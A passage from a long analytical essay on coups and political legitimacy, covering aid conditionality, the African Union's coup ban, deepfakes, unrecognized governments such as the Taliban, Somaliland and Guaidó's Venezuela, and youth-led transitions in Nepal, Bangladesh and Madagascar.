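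Their explanation is that after the Cold War, Western governments began to make aid depend on elections. Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, adds that the Soviet Union's collapse had removed the main alternative source of aid. After 1991, a country that depended heavily on Western aid had a 30% chance of holding an election in a given year after a coup, compared with 12% for a country that depended on it little. Before 1991, dependence on aid made no detectable difference. Donors also seem to have enforced this condition, since Western aid fell by an average of 20% after a coup in the later period but not in the earlier one.

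This research also includes a model of how pressure for elections changes who attempts a coup. A plotter gets a benefit *s*, between 0 and 1, from the current government. A coup succeeds with probability *a*, and he gets nothing if it fails. If it succeeds, he can hold an election, which brings policies worth *m* to him, or try to keep power, which works with probability *b* and is worth 1 to him if it does. He chooses the option with the larger expected value, *m* or *b*, so he attempts the coup only if *a* times that value exceeds *s*.

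With invented figures, let *a* be 0.7 and *m* be 0.5, and suppose that pressure from donors lowers *b* from 0.8 to 0.4.

| | Value of attempting a coup | Plotter with *s* = 0.3 | Plotter with *s* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pressure | 0.56 | Attempts it, then keeps power | Attempts it, then keeps power |
| After the pressure | 0.35 | Attempts it, then holds an election | Doesn't attempt it |

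The second plotter does fairly well under the current government and would gain too little from an election to justify the risk. The rise from 25% to 74% could therefore reflect changes both in how coup leaders behave and in who becomes one. If the model is right, foreign pressure would have caused both. But much else changed when the Cold War ended, and Goemans and Marinov think rising wealth and more professional armies probably also reduced the number of coups.

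Holding an election doesn't make a country democratic. According to a 2016 analysis published by Oxford University Press, researchers have overstated the link between coups and democracy. The coup leader was out of power after 76% of the post-Cold War elections that Goemans and Marinov could check, but in Gabon and Guinea the coup leader won.

Albrecht and colleagues argue that the coup leader's political position matters. They find that in dictatorships, a coup by outsiders roughly doubled the likelihood of a transition to democracy in that year or the next two, while a coup by insiders had no significant effect. Their conclusion that only outsiders' coups open the way to democracy seems too strong, because their estimate for insiders was also positive and the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of coup made a change from one dictatorship to another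 much more likely.

### Did the African Union's ban work?

The African Union's predecessor banned coups in July 2000. *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état* (2014) counts 88 successful military coups in Africa from 1952 to 2012. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts 11 coups from 2020 to 2025. The table gives these counts as yearly averages.

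| Period | Successful coups | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–1989 | 63 | 1.7 |
| 1990 to mid-2000 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Mid-2000 to 2012 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2020–2025 | 11 | 1.8 |

The counts come from different datasets. Few African countries were independent in the 1950s, so the first average understates how common coups later became. The last period also begins with the recent surge, which makes its average look high. Still, most of the early drop came after the ban, not at the end of the Cold War.

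Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016) tested this more formally in *Combating Coups D’État In Africa, 1950–2014* and also found that coup activity fell by more than it had at the end of the Cold War. The African Union seemed to deter coups just as well in countries where they had expected it to lack leverage. Officers there may have cared about disapproval itself, or something other than the ban may have been reducing coups across the continent.

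The decline then reversed. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023) reports that less than 2% of African states had experienced a coup attempt in the two years up to 2018, compared with 13% by the end of 2022. It describes 11 attempts between August 2020 and November 2022, seven of them successful. The countries involved tended to be poor and to have had recent coups, so the union's rule was not the only influence.

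Amani Africa's *Coup d’état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies* argues that lenient enforcement has restored the greatest prize of a coup, recognition as a legitimate leader. In *Are coups really contagious?*, Powell and Salah Ben Hammou suggest that Sudan's generals may have expected a mild response to their 2021 coup because Egypt's generals had faced no meaningful consequences for theirs in 2013. Singh, in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, sees no evidence that one coup sets off another, but agrees that the norm against coups has weakened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* notes that coup leaders can now turn to China or Russia, which weakens American pressure.

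Selection effects make it hard to judge the ban by the coups that still happen. If the ban deters officers who fear exclusion, those who go ahead will mostly be men who don't care about exclusion or who expect readmission. The union would then seem powerless over every coup leader it dealt with, even in years when it deterred many others. According to Africa in Fact, coups have become rarer worldwide but more likely to succeed, as one would expect if plotters with poor prospects had stopped trying.

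### From broadcasts to fakes

Forethought's scenario of a hacked AI adviser applies Singh's theory directly. Plotters who controlled only a television station would now find it harder to convince every officer that the coup had won. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters broadcast from a television station, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer silence the other side. He expects future winners to have allies in the media and to persuade people that their opponents' news is fake.

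Synthetic video can spread a false report of a coup, as it did in December 2025, when an AI-generated reporter announced a coup in France in a video. Nordstrom (2025) reports that the video drew millions of views and alarmed at least one African leader, and that President Macron could not at first get Meta to remove it. But there were no plotters for French officers to join, so the episode doesn't show whether such a video could win over an army.

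Fakes may also help a coup leader who is already in power. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power* describes hundreds of fake clips that show Captain Ibrahim Traoré of Burkina Faso with huge crowds and endorsements from pop stars. The clips suggest wide support while the jihadist insurgency he promised to defeat gets worse.

Suspicion of fakes can hurt a president as well. After a long absence through illness, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a stilted video on December 31, 2018, and some opponents called it a deepfake. Soldiers then attempted a coup but failed. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* says forensic analysis has not shown the video to be fake. A president who appeals to the public by phone during a coup, as Erdoğan did, might now have to prove that the call is real.

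## Cases of control without recognition and recognition without control

The effects of control and recognition are hard to separate in the records of coups, but a few groups have had one without the other. The Taliban govern Afghanistan, although only Russia formally recognizes their government. More than 50 states recognized Juan Guaidó as president of Venezuela, but he never ran a ministry there.

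### The Taliban since 2021

The Taliban, an Islamist movement that fought the Western-backed Afghan republic for almost 20 years, took Kabul on August 15, 2021. No rival government has held much Afghan territory since, so the Taliban would probably pass Taft's test of effective control.

The Taliban had also ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001. Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognized that regime, while the government it had driven out of Kabul kept the UN seat. It lasted about five years and collapsed within weeks of an American-led invasion. The present regime has already lasted slightly longer, though only Russia has formally recognized it, in July 2025. The number of states that recognize a government is therefore a poor guide to how long it will survive.

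Several states exchange ambassadors with the Taliban without recognizing them. The dates in the table come from IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026).

| Country | Its ambassador presented papers in Kabul | It accepted the Taliban's ambassador |
|---|---|---|
| China | September 2023 | January 2024 |
| United Arab Emirates | November 2025 | August 2024 |
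| Uzbekistan | November 2024 | October 2024 |
| Qatar | December 2025 | Not listed |
| Russia | Not listed | January 2026 |
| Belarus | November 2026 | Not listed |

Belarus's ambassador to Afghanistan doesn't live there. Former diplomats quoted in IANS's *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026) explain that a non-resident ambassador lets a government talk to Kabul without reopening an embassy or recognizing the Taliban government. Germany has reportedly approved visas for four more Afghan diplomats, but its officials insist that such technical cooperation is not recognition, according to Ariana News' *Germany reportedly approves visas for four new Afghan diplomats* (2026).

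The Washington Institute's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy*, by Aaron Zelin, argues that the Taliban won all this without significant concessions on the treatment of women or their ties to al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. Girls still cannot attend secondary school or university. The governments that meet the Taliban most often are the least inclined to raise these subjects. Iran now meets them most often, and India ranks eighth. Western governments' share of the Taliban's diplomatic contacts has dropped from about one-sixth to one-twentieth.

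Control of Afghanistan still gave foreign governments a reason to deal with the Taliban, because only whoever runs the country can provide some of what they want. Central Asian governments want trade routes through Afghanistan to ports farther south. European governments want to deport Afghans and need Kabul's permission to land the planes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties* reports that a Taliban delegation discussed returns in Brussels in June 2026 with EU officials and 15 member states, and that Germany deported 31 Afghan men the next month.

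The Taliban control Afghanistan but do not hold its UN seat, and they have only limited access to money. When Kabul fell, the Afghan central bank had about $7 billion in the United States, which Washington froze. In 2022 Washington moved half of this to a fund in Switzerland that the Taliban don't control. Foreign companies are interested in Afghan minerals, but Hürriyet Daily News reports that sanctions and the lack of wider recognition still deter investment. The effects of sanctions and non-recognition are hard to separate. A bank may refuse an Afghan payment because it fears an American fine, and it might still refuse if every state in Europe recognized the Taliban. The Washington Institute counts US Treasury licenses, which permit dealings that sanctions would otherwise forbid, among Washington's strongest remaining sources of leverage.

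None of this shows how many Afghans think the Taliban are entitled to rule. People who could be detained for criticizing a government have good reason to tell an interviewer they support it.

### Somaliland and Taiwan

Somaliland, in northwestern Somalia, declared independence in 1991 after the central government collapsed. It has its own currency, army and courts. In 2024 its president lost an election and handed over power, whereas the Taliban have never let Afghans vote them out.

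No UN member recognized Somaliland for 34 years. It could not borrow from the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund in its own name, and foreign companies had to consider whether Somalia might challenge their contracts. In 2018 Somalia's parliament voted to ban the Dubai company DP World over its deal to run Somaliland's port at Berbera, but DP World stayed because Somaliland controlled the port.

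Isolation may also have made the government more acceptable at home. The political scientist Nicholas Eubank argued in 2012 that because Somaliland's leaders were ineligible for most foreign aid, they had to raise money from local taxpayers and give them a say in return. Clan elders and merchants used this leverage to demand representative institutions. This explanation is plausible but rests on one country, and many poor governments that receive little aid have not become more representative.

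*ANTICIPATION DEFICIT* (Idaan, 2026), an openly partisan account, dates Israel's recognition of Somaliland to December 26, 2025, and says the two have since exchanged ambassadors. Somaliland had been holding elections for more than two decades, so better government is unlikely to explain the timing. Somaliland's position across the Gulf of Aden from Yemen had become much more valuable to Israel after the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began attacking Israel and ships in the Red Sea. The United States has not followed Israel. In November 2026 it reaffirmed its recognition of Somalia's sovereignty, including over Somaliland, according to Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026).

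Somaliland also lacks acceptance in part of the territory it claims. In 2023, local forces that wanted to remain in Somalia drove Somaliland's army from the eastern city of Las Anod. Black Agenda Report's *Somaliland and Sovereignty in the Horn and the Red Sea Region* (2026), which opposes secession, treats the victory in what is now Somalia's Northeast State as a source of hope for national unity. Foreign recognition of Somaliland would do little to persuade people who have already fought its army to accept its rule.

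Taiwan is richer and much better connected. Its government, the Republic of China, held China's UN seat until 1971 and had lost most of its formal recognition by the end of that decade. By early 2024 only 12 states recognized it, including the Holy See. Taiwan still has elected presidents and its own army, and it makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips.

The United States gives Taiwan most of the benefits of recognition without formally recognizing its government. When the United States switched its embassy to Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which applies American laws that refer to foreign countries or governments to Taiwan as well. Under the act, the absence of recognition doesn't affect Taiwan's ownership of property or its right to sue. A nominally private institute does the work of an embassy. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002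 as a "separate customs territory", but Beijing's objections keep it out of bodies that only states can join.

Taiwan and Somaliland have had representative offices in each other's capitals since 2020. Benedict (2026), in *Recognition By Exclusion*, sees this as a way for excluded governments to get around the usual diplomatic barriers. Each gains a partner, but neither can get the other a seat at the UN.

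Taiwan is a poor model for a newly empowered group. It built its ministries, trade ties and alliance with the United States while most Western states still recognized it, and by 1979 American companies and members of Congress had strong reasons to maintain the relationship. A group that had just seized an island would have no such foreign support.

### Why armed groups run courts and collect taxes

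The Taliban governed parts of Afghanistan long before they took Kabul. During the war their judges settled disputes over land, debts and marriages in districts that the republic claimed to run. The political scientist Adam Baczko studied these courts and found that they attracted people partly because the republic's judges were slow and corrupt.

The economist Mancur Olson suggested in 1993 why armed men might govern even if they care only about money. Suppose a village grows crops worth 100 a year. If a gang takes the whole harvest, the villagers will plant much less and the gang will get only 10 in each later year. If it takes 30 and keeps other thieves away, they will go on planting and it can collect 30 every year. After four years, plunder has brought in 130 and taxation 120, but after five, plunder has brought in 140 and taxation 150. The gang therefore has a reason to protect the village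 only if it expects to stay.

Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra tested this idea in eastern Congo and found that the kind of government armed groups set up depended on what they could tax. When the price of coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics, jumped in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, offered protection and taxed the output. A rise in the price of gold did not have this effect at gold mines, because miners can hide gold in a pocket. Armed groups instead set up taxes in the villages where gold miners lived and spent their money.

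Ana Arjona's *Rebelocracy* (2016) compares Colombian communities where guerrillas or paramilitaries were present. Where local institutions already settled disputes well and residents considered them legitimate, residents were better able to resist together, and the armed group often limited itself to security and taxes. Where such institutions were weak, the group tended to control disputes, schooling and even private conduct. This is some of the best evidence that legitimacy limits power, because an armed group that could have killed the local judge often had to leave him in charge of his court. But the communities with good courts may also have been better organized in other ways, which would have helped them resist regardless of what they thought of their judges.

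It is harder to tell whether rebel courts win consent. A farmer who walks for a day to bring his case to a Taliban judge shows more acceptance than one who pays a tax at gunpoint. But he may only want a ruling that somebody will enforce, and once the rebels have driven out every other judge, his choice is weak evidence of consent. If he wins a land dispute, he also gains an interest in the rebels' survival, because he could lose the land if the republic came back. In Hurd's terms, that is self-interest, and it could last for years without turning into a belief that the rebels are entitled to rule.

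AI could do much of the paperwork for a rebel group's courts and keep the group's tax records, but it would be less help in persuading both sides of a land dispute to accept the judge.

### The Islamic State

In June 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and declared a caliphate. At its height it ruled somewhere between 8 and 12 million people in Iraq and Syria. It ran courts, fined shopkeepers, repaired roads and issued birth certificates.

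The Islamic State governed Mosul largely with the civil servants who already worked there. The journalist Rukmini Callimachi, who collected thousands of pages of the group's records for *The New York Times*, described in 2018 how it ordered them back to work soon after taking the city, and most complied. Berlin's senior officials had refused to work for Kapp, but Kapp's men were much less willing to kill them than the Islamic State was to kill officials in Mosul. The Iraqi government also kept paying many of Mosul's officials until 2015, and the Islamic State took a share of their salaries. A working bureaucracy is therefore weak evidence that officials accept their new ruler.

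Some residents of Mosul thought the Islamic State governed better than the Iraqi government it had replaced. The political scientist Mara Revkin surveyed people in the city after the group's defeat and found that those who had seen an improvement in governance were more likely to have stayed under its rule. But Shiites and Christians had to flee regardless of what they thought of its services, and some people who stayed may have praised the services to justify their decision.

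The Islamic State's losses were a better test of whether residents complied out of belief, since sincere believers should be the last to stop. As Iraqi troops closed in on western Mosul in 2017, the group shot residents who tried to leave, evidently not expecting loyalty to keep them there. The UN human rights office reported more than 200 such deaths in about two weeks.

No state recognized the Islamic State's caliphate, though tens of thousands of foreign recruits accepted it and jihadist groups elsewhere pledged allegiance to it. Smugglers bought its oil, but it had no lawful way to export anything or use foreign banks. Iraq eventually stopped paying public employees in the group's territory, whose salaries the group had taxed, and American aircraft bombed buildings where it stored cash. The group lost Mosul in July 2017 and its last village in Syria in March 2019.

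Armies destroyed the Islamic State, and lack of diplomatic recognition alone would not have done so. But its rejection by almost every government made the war easier to wage, because no state was willing to defend it or even call for negotiations. The Islamic State gave its neighbors little reason to tolerate it, since it denied that their borders were valid and organized attacks in their cities. The Taliban, by contrast, assured their neighbors that they had no ambitions beyond Afghanistan.

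### Hezbollah inside the Lebanese state

Hezbollah, a Shiite party and armed movement that Iran helped found in the 1980s, has never sought recognition as Lebanon's government. It has held seats in parliament since 1992 and in most cabinets since 2005, while keeping its own army and an extensive network of clinics, schools and charities. Foreign governments that would not meet its commanders could still deal with a Lebanese government that included its ministers.

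In May 2008 Lebanon's cabinet ordered the closure of the private telephone network used by Hezbollah's fighters. Within days, Hezbollah's men took over much of west Beirut. The cabinet withdrew the order, and a settlement reached in Qatar gave the party and its allies enough cabinet seats to block major decisions. Hezbollah had used force to gain a legal veto, which was more useful to it than occupying ministries by force would have been. It also lost support because of the fighting, since it had long told other Lebanese that it would use its weapons only against Israel.

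Acceptance of Hezbollah depends heavily on religious community. In an early 2024 survey by the research network Arab Barometer, 85% of Lebanese Shiites said they had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the party, compared with 9% of Sunnis and 6% of Christians. Shiites could give it votes and recruits, but it needed deals with other parties to govern anyone else.

Hezbollah's standing inside the Lebanese state declined after Israel killed many of its leaders and fighters in 2024. In July 2025 Lebanon's central bank barred licensed financial institutions from dealing with al-Qard al-Hassan, a lender tied to Hezbollah. The following month the cabinet asked the army for a plan to bring all weapons under state control. Hezbollah said it would treat the decision as if it did not exist. For years the cabinet had approved policy statements that allowed for armed "resistance" to Israel, and it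 changed its position only after Hezbollah had lost much of its strength. In this case legitimacy seems to have followed power more than limited it.

### Guaidó and the gold in London

In January 2019, Venezuela's opposition-controlled National Assembly declared that President Nicolás Maduro had usurped his office after a flawed election. The Assembly interpreted the constitution as making its president, Juan Guaidó, interim president of the country. More than 50 states recognized him, according to the Buenos Aires Times.

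Maduro kept control of the army, the ministries and the oil fields. On April 30, 2019, Guaidó appeared near an air base in Caracas with a small group of soldiers and called on the rest of the armed forces to join him, but few did. An officer who believed that Guaidó was the lawful president still had to consider whether other officers would act on that belief, and by the afternoon it was fairly clear that most would not.

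Even Guaidó's foreign supporters hedged. The UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) records that Britain recognized Guaidó on February 4, 2019, but left its ambassador in Caracas and continued to accept Maduro's ambassador in London. Britain also refused to give Guaidó's representative diplomatic status. British citizens in Venezuela might need help from the police, whom Guaidó did not control.

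His recognition mattered more in London, where the Bank of England held Venezuelan gold worth about $1.95 billion. IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026) reports that the bank had already declined a request to withdraw some of the reserves in 2018, citing rules against money laundering. In July 2019 Guaidó appointed his own board for Venezuela's central bank, which left the Bank of England with conflicting instructions from two boards. Deutsche Bank had the same problem with about $120 million it owed from a gold deal, and it paid the money to court-appointed receivers.

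Maduro's board sued for the gold in May 2020. The first judge held that Britain had recognized Guaidó, so he was the president as far as English courts were concerned. The Court of Appeal was less sure, and thought Britain might have recognized Guaidó as the person entitled to be president while implicitly accepting that Maduro exercised the president's powers. The embassies seemed to be evidence for this reading.

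In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected that distinction. Under the one voice principle, English courts must accept the government's statement about whom it recognizes as a foreign head of state. Britain's statement was clear, so English courts could not treat Maduro as president for any purpose, however much of Venezuela he controlled. Taft, by contrast, had looked for evidence of control.

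This did not fully settle the case, because Venezuela's highest court had declared Guaidó's appointments void. The UK Supreme Court sent that issue back to a lower court and warned that English judges could not give effect to any ruling that depended on Guaidó not being president. In June 2023, the Court of Appeal refused to recognize the Venezuelan rulings (Prager, 2023, *Should the Judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be Recognised*).

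By then Guaidó's own side had abandoned him. In 2021, opposition negotiators signed a memorandum with Maduro's government to start talks. According to CSIS's *The Interim Government of Venezuela Was Dissolved by Its Own Promoters*, this meant formally recognizing Maduro and his institutions, which undermined Guaidó's claim. On December 30, 2022, the opposition's Assembly voted 72 to 29, with eight abstentions, to dissolve the interim government. Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency* notes that Britain then withdrew its recognition of Guaidó and recognized neither man.

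American forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. The United States recognized her government, according to Phenomenal World's *Producing Scarcity* (2026). Britain did not, and Fox News reported that the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, suggested in Parliament two days after the capture that Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England would probably stay there for that reason.

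Earthquakes on June 24 killed more than 6,000 Venezuelans, and the need for money brought the rival claimants together. *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (Maturana, 2026) reports that the government and part of the opposition agreed in August to seek the gold jointly to pay for reconstruction. The money would go through accounts at the US Treasury, and international auditors would check how Venezuela spent it. An opposition source admitted worrying that the government would otherwise steal it. In October the two sides named a joint six-person panel to press Britain, according to *Venezuela Forms Gold Panel of 6 for London* (The Rio Times, 2026).

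The English case was about which of two boards could instruct the Bank of England. If both sides sign the same instruction, the court has much less to decide. In August, however, the Bank was still waiting for a legal ruling, and on October 28 Rodríguez again demanded the gold, as Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026) reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York* cites a *Financial Times* report that a deal to move the gold to New York was near. Neither Maduro nor Guaidó was ever able to spend the reserves, which are now worth about $4 billion, roughly twice their value at the time of the Supreme Court's judgment.

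### Comparing the cases

| Group | What it controlled | Who accepted it | What refusal cost it | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taliban | Almost all of Afghanistan | Russia formally, many other states in practice | UN seat, reserves abroad, investment | In power since 2021 |
| Somaliland | Most of the territory it claims | Many residents, though fewer in the east, and Israel | UN seat, development loans | Self-governing since 1991 |
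| Taiwan | Taiwan and smaller islands | Its voters, markets and about a dozen states | UN seat, membership of many international bodies | Self-governing, though China claims it |
| Islamic State | Parts of Iraq and Syria | Recruits and allied jihadists | Lawful trade, banks, any foreign protector | Lost its last territory in 2019 |
| Hezbollah | An army, services and a share of government | Most Shiites, and for years the cabinet | Access to banks, wider support at home | Cabinet moved to disarm it in 2025 |
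| Guaidó | Some assets abroad, almost nothing in Venezuela | More than 50 states | The army's refusal left him unable to govern | Own side dissolved his government |

Groups that controlled territory could usually get other governments to deal with them, as long as they did not threaten those governments too much. Formal recognition mattered most for things outside the territory, such as a UN seat or gold deposited in London. Recognition let Guaidó stop Maduro from taking the gold, but it did not make any Venezuelan regiment obey him, and the soldiers' refusal mattered more than foreign approval in deciding who governed in Caracas.

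The forty officers and engineers in the hypothetical coup could therefore expect trade delegations and visiting consuls within a few years if they kept control. They might wait much longer for the $2 billion in London. Their opponents could use recognition to keep the money from them, but probably not to remove them from power.

But these are famous cases, and people tend to remember rulers who survived against the odds or failed spectacularly. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan, governed itself for about 30 years without recognition from any UN member. In September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked, and the local government surrendered within a day. Nearly all the Armenians left. In 2022, a writer could have listed it with Somaliland as a durable unrecognized government. Its survival had depended on Armenia's help and Russia's willingness to restrain Azerbaijan, and Taiwan's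 may depend just as heavily on decisions by the United States and China.

Unlike Guaidó, Libya's rebels took their country's capital after winning foreign recognition. France recognized their National Transitional Council in March 2011, when it held little beyond the east of the country, and by August the council's forces were in Tripoli. Recognition later helped the council get access to frozen Libyan money. But the council already had fighters and a city, and NATO was bombing its enemy, so recognition added to some control that it had won for itself, which Guaidó lacked.

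None of these groups could replace its soldiers and clerks with machines. The Taliban had tens of thousands of fighters, and the Islamic State needed Mosul's old civil servants to keep the water running. If a much smaller group could use AI to control a country, neighboring states might find it just as useful to deal with, but they might also fear it more.

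## Cases of new movements and AI candidates seeking office

In September 2025, young protesters in Nepal brought down their government in two days, but they had no legal power to appoint a new one. They had huge crowds, and they used a chat server to pick a candidate for interim prime minister. They had no army like the Taliban's and no foreign backing like Guaidó's.

### A vote on Discord

The protests were about corruption and a ban on popular social media apps. On September 8, security forces killed 19 people. The next day, crowds set fire to the parliament building, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. Protesters had been planning slogans and meeting places on Discord, an app used mostly by gamers, in a server called Youth Against Corruption. The server belonged to Hami Nepal, a nonprofit with no political party. After Oli resigned, people on the server began asking who should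 lead the country and whether anyone understood what the constitution said about it.

More than 10,000 people joined the debate, including many Nepalis abroad, according to Al Jazeera's *‘More egalitarian’*. About 6,000 more who could not get in watched on YouTube. The five-person shortlist included a mayor, an independent politician and a lawyer known on YouTube as Random Nepali. Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice, won. She had helped jail a serving minister for corruption, and a later government had tried and failed to impeach her. Gyawali (2026), in *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election*, reports that 7,586 of the server's 154,300 members voted and that Karki got 50%.

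About 3,800 accounts chose her, in a country of 30 million people. Nobody could check whether the people behind them were Nepali or had voted only once. One participant told the organizers that they had set the agenda even though "we don't know you". A critic quoted by Decode, an Indian news site, thought it more likely that a core group had already chosen a respected, neutral figure and used Discord to "stage a public spectacle of ratification".

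Even if the critic is right, the poll could still have mattered. It gave the protesters one candidate to put forward and everyone else some reason to expect the crowds would accept her. But I doubt just any winner would have been enough. If Random Nepali had won with the same 3,800 votes, the president could have ignored the result much more easily.

### How the choice became binding

The vote was not binding. Nieman Reports' *Nepal’s Discord Revolution and the Press* describes how the army stepped in and convened talks on an interim government, with some protesters taking part. The young people on Discord were therefore choosing whom to propose in talks the army arranged.

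President Ram Chandra Poudel appointed Karki on September 12. International IDEA's *Nepal appoints first female prime minister following violent unrest* (2025) notes that Nepal's constitution bars former Supreme Court judges from public office. Poudel relied on Article 61 and claimed exceptional powers to keep the country stable. He then dissolved parliament on Karki's recommendation. The appointment was legally doubtful, but officials already recognized the president who made it. Kapp had no appointment from a recognized president to show the officials in Berlin.

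Karki promised to stay in office no more than six months. Her government held the election on March 5, 2026, as promised, despite what The Kathmandu Post's *Against all odds Sushila Karki does it* (2026) calls widespread doubts. She handed over power on March 27, about two weeks later than promised. More than 800,000 new voters had registered, over two-thirds of them from Generation Z, according to Chatham House's *Nepal's general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (2026). Turnout was about 60%.

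The new prime minister was Balendra Shah, a 35-year-old rapper and engineer who had been mayor of Kathmandu. He beat Oli by almost 50,000 votes in a constituency that Oli had won six times. Hogan Lovells' *Nepal* gives Shah's Rastriya Swatantra Party 182 of the 275 seats, two short of a two-thirds majority, while the Nepali Congress won 38 and Oli's party 25. Many people on Discord had wanted Shah as interim leader, but the moderators said they could not reach him, and he later endorsed Karki.

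Millions of voters settled a question that a few thousand accounts could not, and even they chose a man who had already held office and a party that had existed since 2022. Shah also drew on religious tradition for standing. *A generational change in Nepali politics* (Rana, 2026) describes how he took the oath at 12:34 p.m., a time chosen by Vedic numerology, while 108 Hindu priests and 17 Buddhist monks chanted. Within a day, his government had taken Oli into custody.

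### Bangladesh's students and Muhammad Yunus

Bangladesh's students had faced the same problem a year earlier. Their protests against job quotas grew into an uprising, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India on August 5, 2024. The army chief announced plans for an interim government. The student leaders said they would reject a military one and proposed Muhammad Yunus, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on small loans to the poor, as its leader. The president agreed after he and the heads of the armed forces met with the students, and Yunus took office on August 8.

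The constitution no longer provided for a caretaker government, so the president asked the Supreme Court for an opinion, and the court approved the arrangement. Two student leaders joined Yunus's cabinet. While protesters filled the streets, the students could block a government they disliked, but they needed Yunus's reputation to reassure officials, lenders and foreign governments who had barely heard of them.

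Some of the students founded the National Citizen Party in February 2025, and they found out how much support they had of their own when Yunus held an election in February 2026. He had been in office for 18 months by then, whereas Karki held an election less than six months after taking office. The students' party won six of the 300 directly elected seats, while the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, founded in 1978, won more than 200. Millions of people had joined or supported the students' uprising, but most voters did not want the students to govern. The result does not measure the movement's popularity alone, because the new party had only a year to build local branches and lost some supporters by allying with an Islamist party.

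### Madagascar's colonel

Protests over water and electricity cuts began in Madagascar on September 25, 2025. A Facebook group called Gen Z Madagascar led them, according to IDOS's *Youth movements*. When an elite army unit changed sides in October, President Andry Rajoelina fled. Power went to Colonel Michael Randrianirina, who had his own soldiers, rather than to the protesters.

Randrianirina came to power with a court's help. Under Madagascar's constitution, the president of the Senate should have taken over, but the Senate had just removed him. *The Madagascar upheaval*, from the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, explains that the High Constitutional Court used this gap to justify inviting Randrianirina to become head of state. He denies that it was a coup and says the court gave him power legally. The African Union suspended Madagascar anyway, under its rule against coups.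 The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, did not, because of the court's decision.

The court's decision required him to hold elections within 60 days, according to the think tank Amani Africa, which ISS cites, but he gave himself two years.

The young protesters had wanted protection, and some were grateful for it. But Olivia Rafetison, who led a coalition of protest groups, said in Reuters' *After army coup, Madagascar's Gen Z demand a voice* (2025) that it "went from 'protecting the people' to taking power". Colonel Randrianirina received her and other leaders on the night of the coup, but the soldiers were tired and soon ended the conversation. The new government later made almost 600 appointments without consulting the movement, as wa Nciko (2026) complains in *From Gen Z revolt to junta control*, and within a month Randrianirina had made clear that he meant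 to run for president. By April 2026 the authorities had arrested several protesters. His spokesperson said the presidency had nothing to do with the arrests, because Madagascar has a separation of powers, according to Savage (2026) in *In Madagascar, arrests of Gen Z protesters fuel fears*.

The protesters may have had no better choice. Ketakandriana Rafitoson of Transparency International told Reuters that only an armed unit could stop the bloodshed quickly, since the president had fled and no credible civilian was ready to replace him. But Nepal's army also controlled the capital and still let a retired judge take office.

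### Regional pressure for an election date

SADC has pressed Randrianirina for a timetable while continuing to treat him as Madagascar's representative. According to SADC (2026), he attended the bloc's online summit on June 29, 2026, where other members called for the release of political prisoners, an end to arbitrary arrests of "Generation Z members", and time-bound reforms leading to an elected government. The summit also approved a liaison office in the capital. SAnews' *SADC approves new measures to support Madagascar reform process* (2026) adds that SADC will receive quarterly reports, and that any missed milestone should be reported straight to the three countries that handle security matters for the bloc.

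This annoyed Randrianirina, who suspected that his opponents had influenced SADC, according to Africa Intelligence's *Relations between junta and SADC go south* (2026). SADC was gentler at its next summit, in August, where it welcomed "constructive engagement" and mentioned a return to constitutional normality, but not prisoners or a deadline. allAfrica reported that on his way home Randrianirina told reporters he had not fixed an election for July 2027, although his office had published something different.

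The electoral commission had proposed a constitutional referendum in June 2027 and a presidential election that October. By November 2026 the authorities had still not made either date official, and the second looked increasingly unlikely. allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026) sets out the obstacles:

- The council of churches that runs the national consultation does not plan to publish its conclusions until after May 2027, and the new constitution depends on them.
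- Three-quarters of the National Assembly must approve the draft.
- The authorities must call voters to the polls 90 days before the referendum.
- The presidential election must follow the new constitution's rules, so it will need a new electoral law.

If the authorities wait for the Assembly's approval before calling the vote, the referendum could hardly take place before September 2027. Envoys from the United Nations, the African Union and SADC have reportedly expressed concern. The draft 2027 budget includes money for both votes, according to allAfrica, so the government has not openly abandoned the plan. But Oeil d'Afrique's *Transition à Madagascar* (2026) notes that no text binding on the government sets the transition's length at 24 months.

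Foreign pressure has produced meetings, reports and a draft timetable, but no firm date. SADC could still suspend Madagascar, but it accepted the colonel because a court appointed him, so it would need to explain why that appointment no longer counts.

### AI as the candidate

AI had little to do with any of these movements, which relied on Discord, Facebook, TikTok and crowds. A few people, however, have presented an AI system as a candidate, a party leader or a minister.

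| AI system | Human behind it | Result | What success required |
|---|---|---|---|
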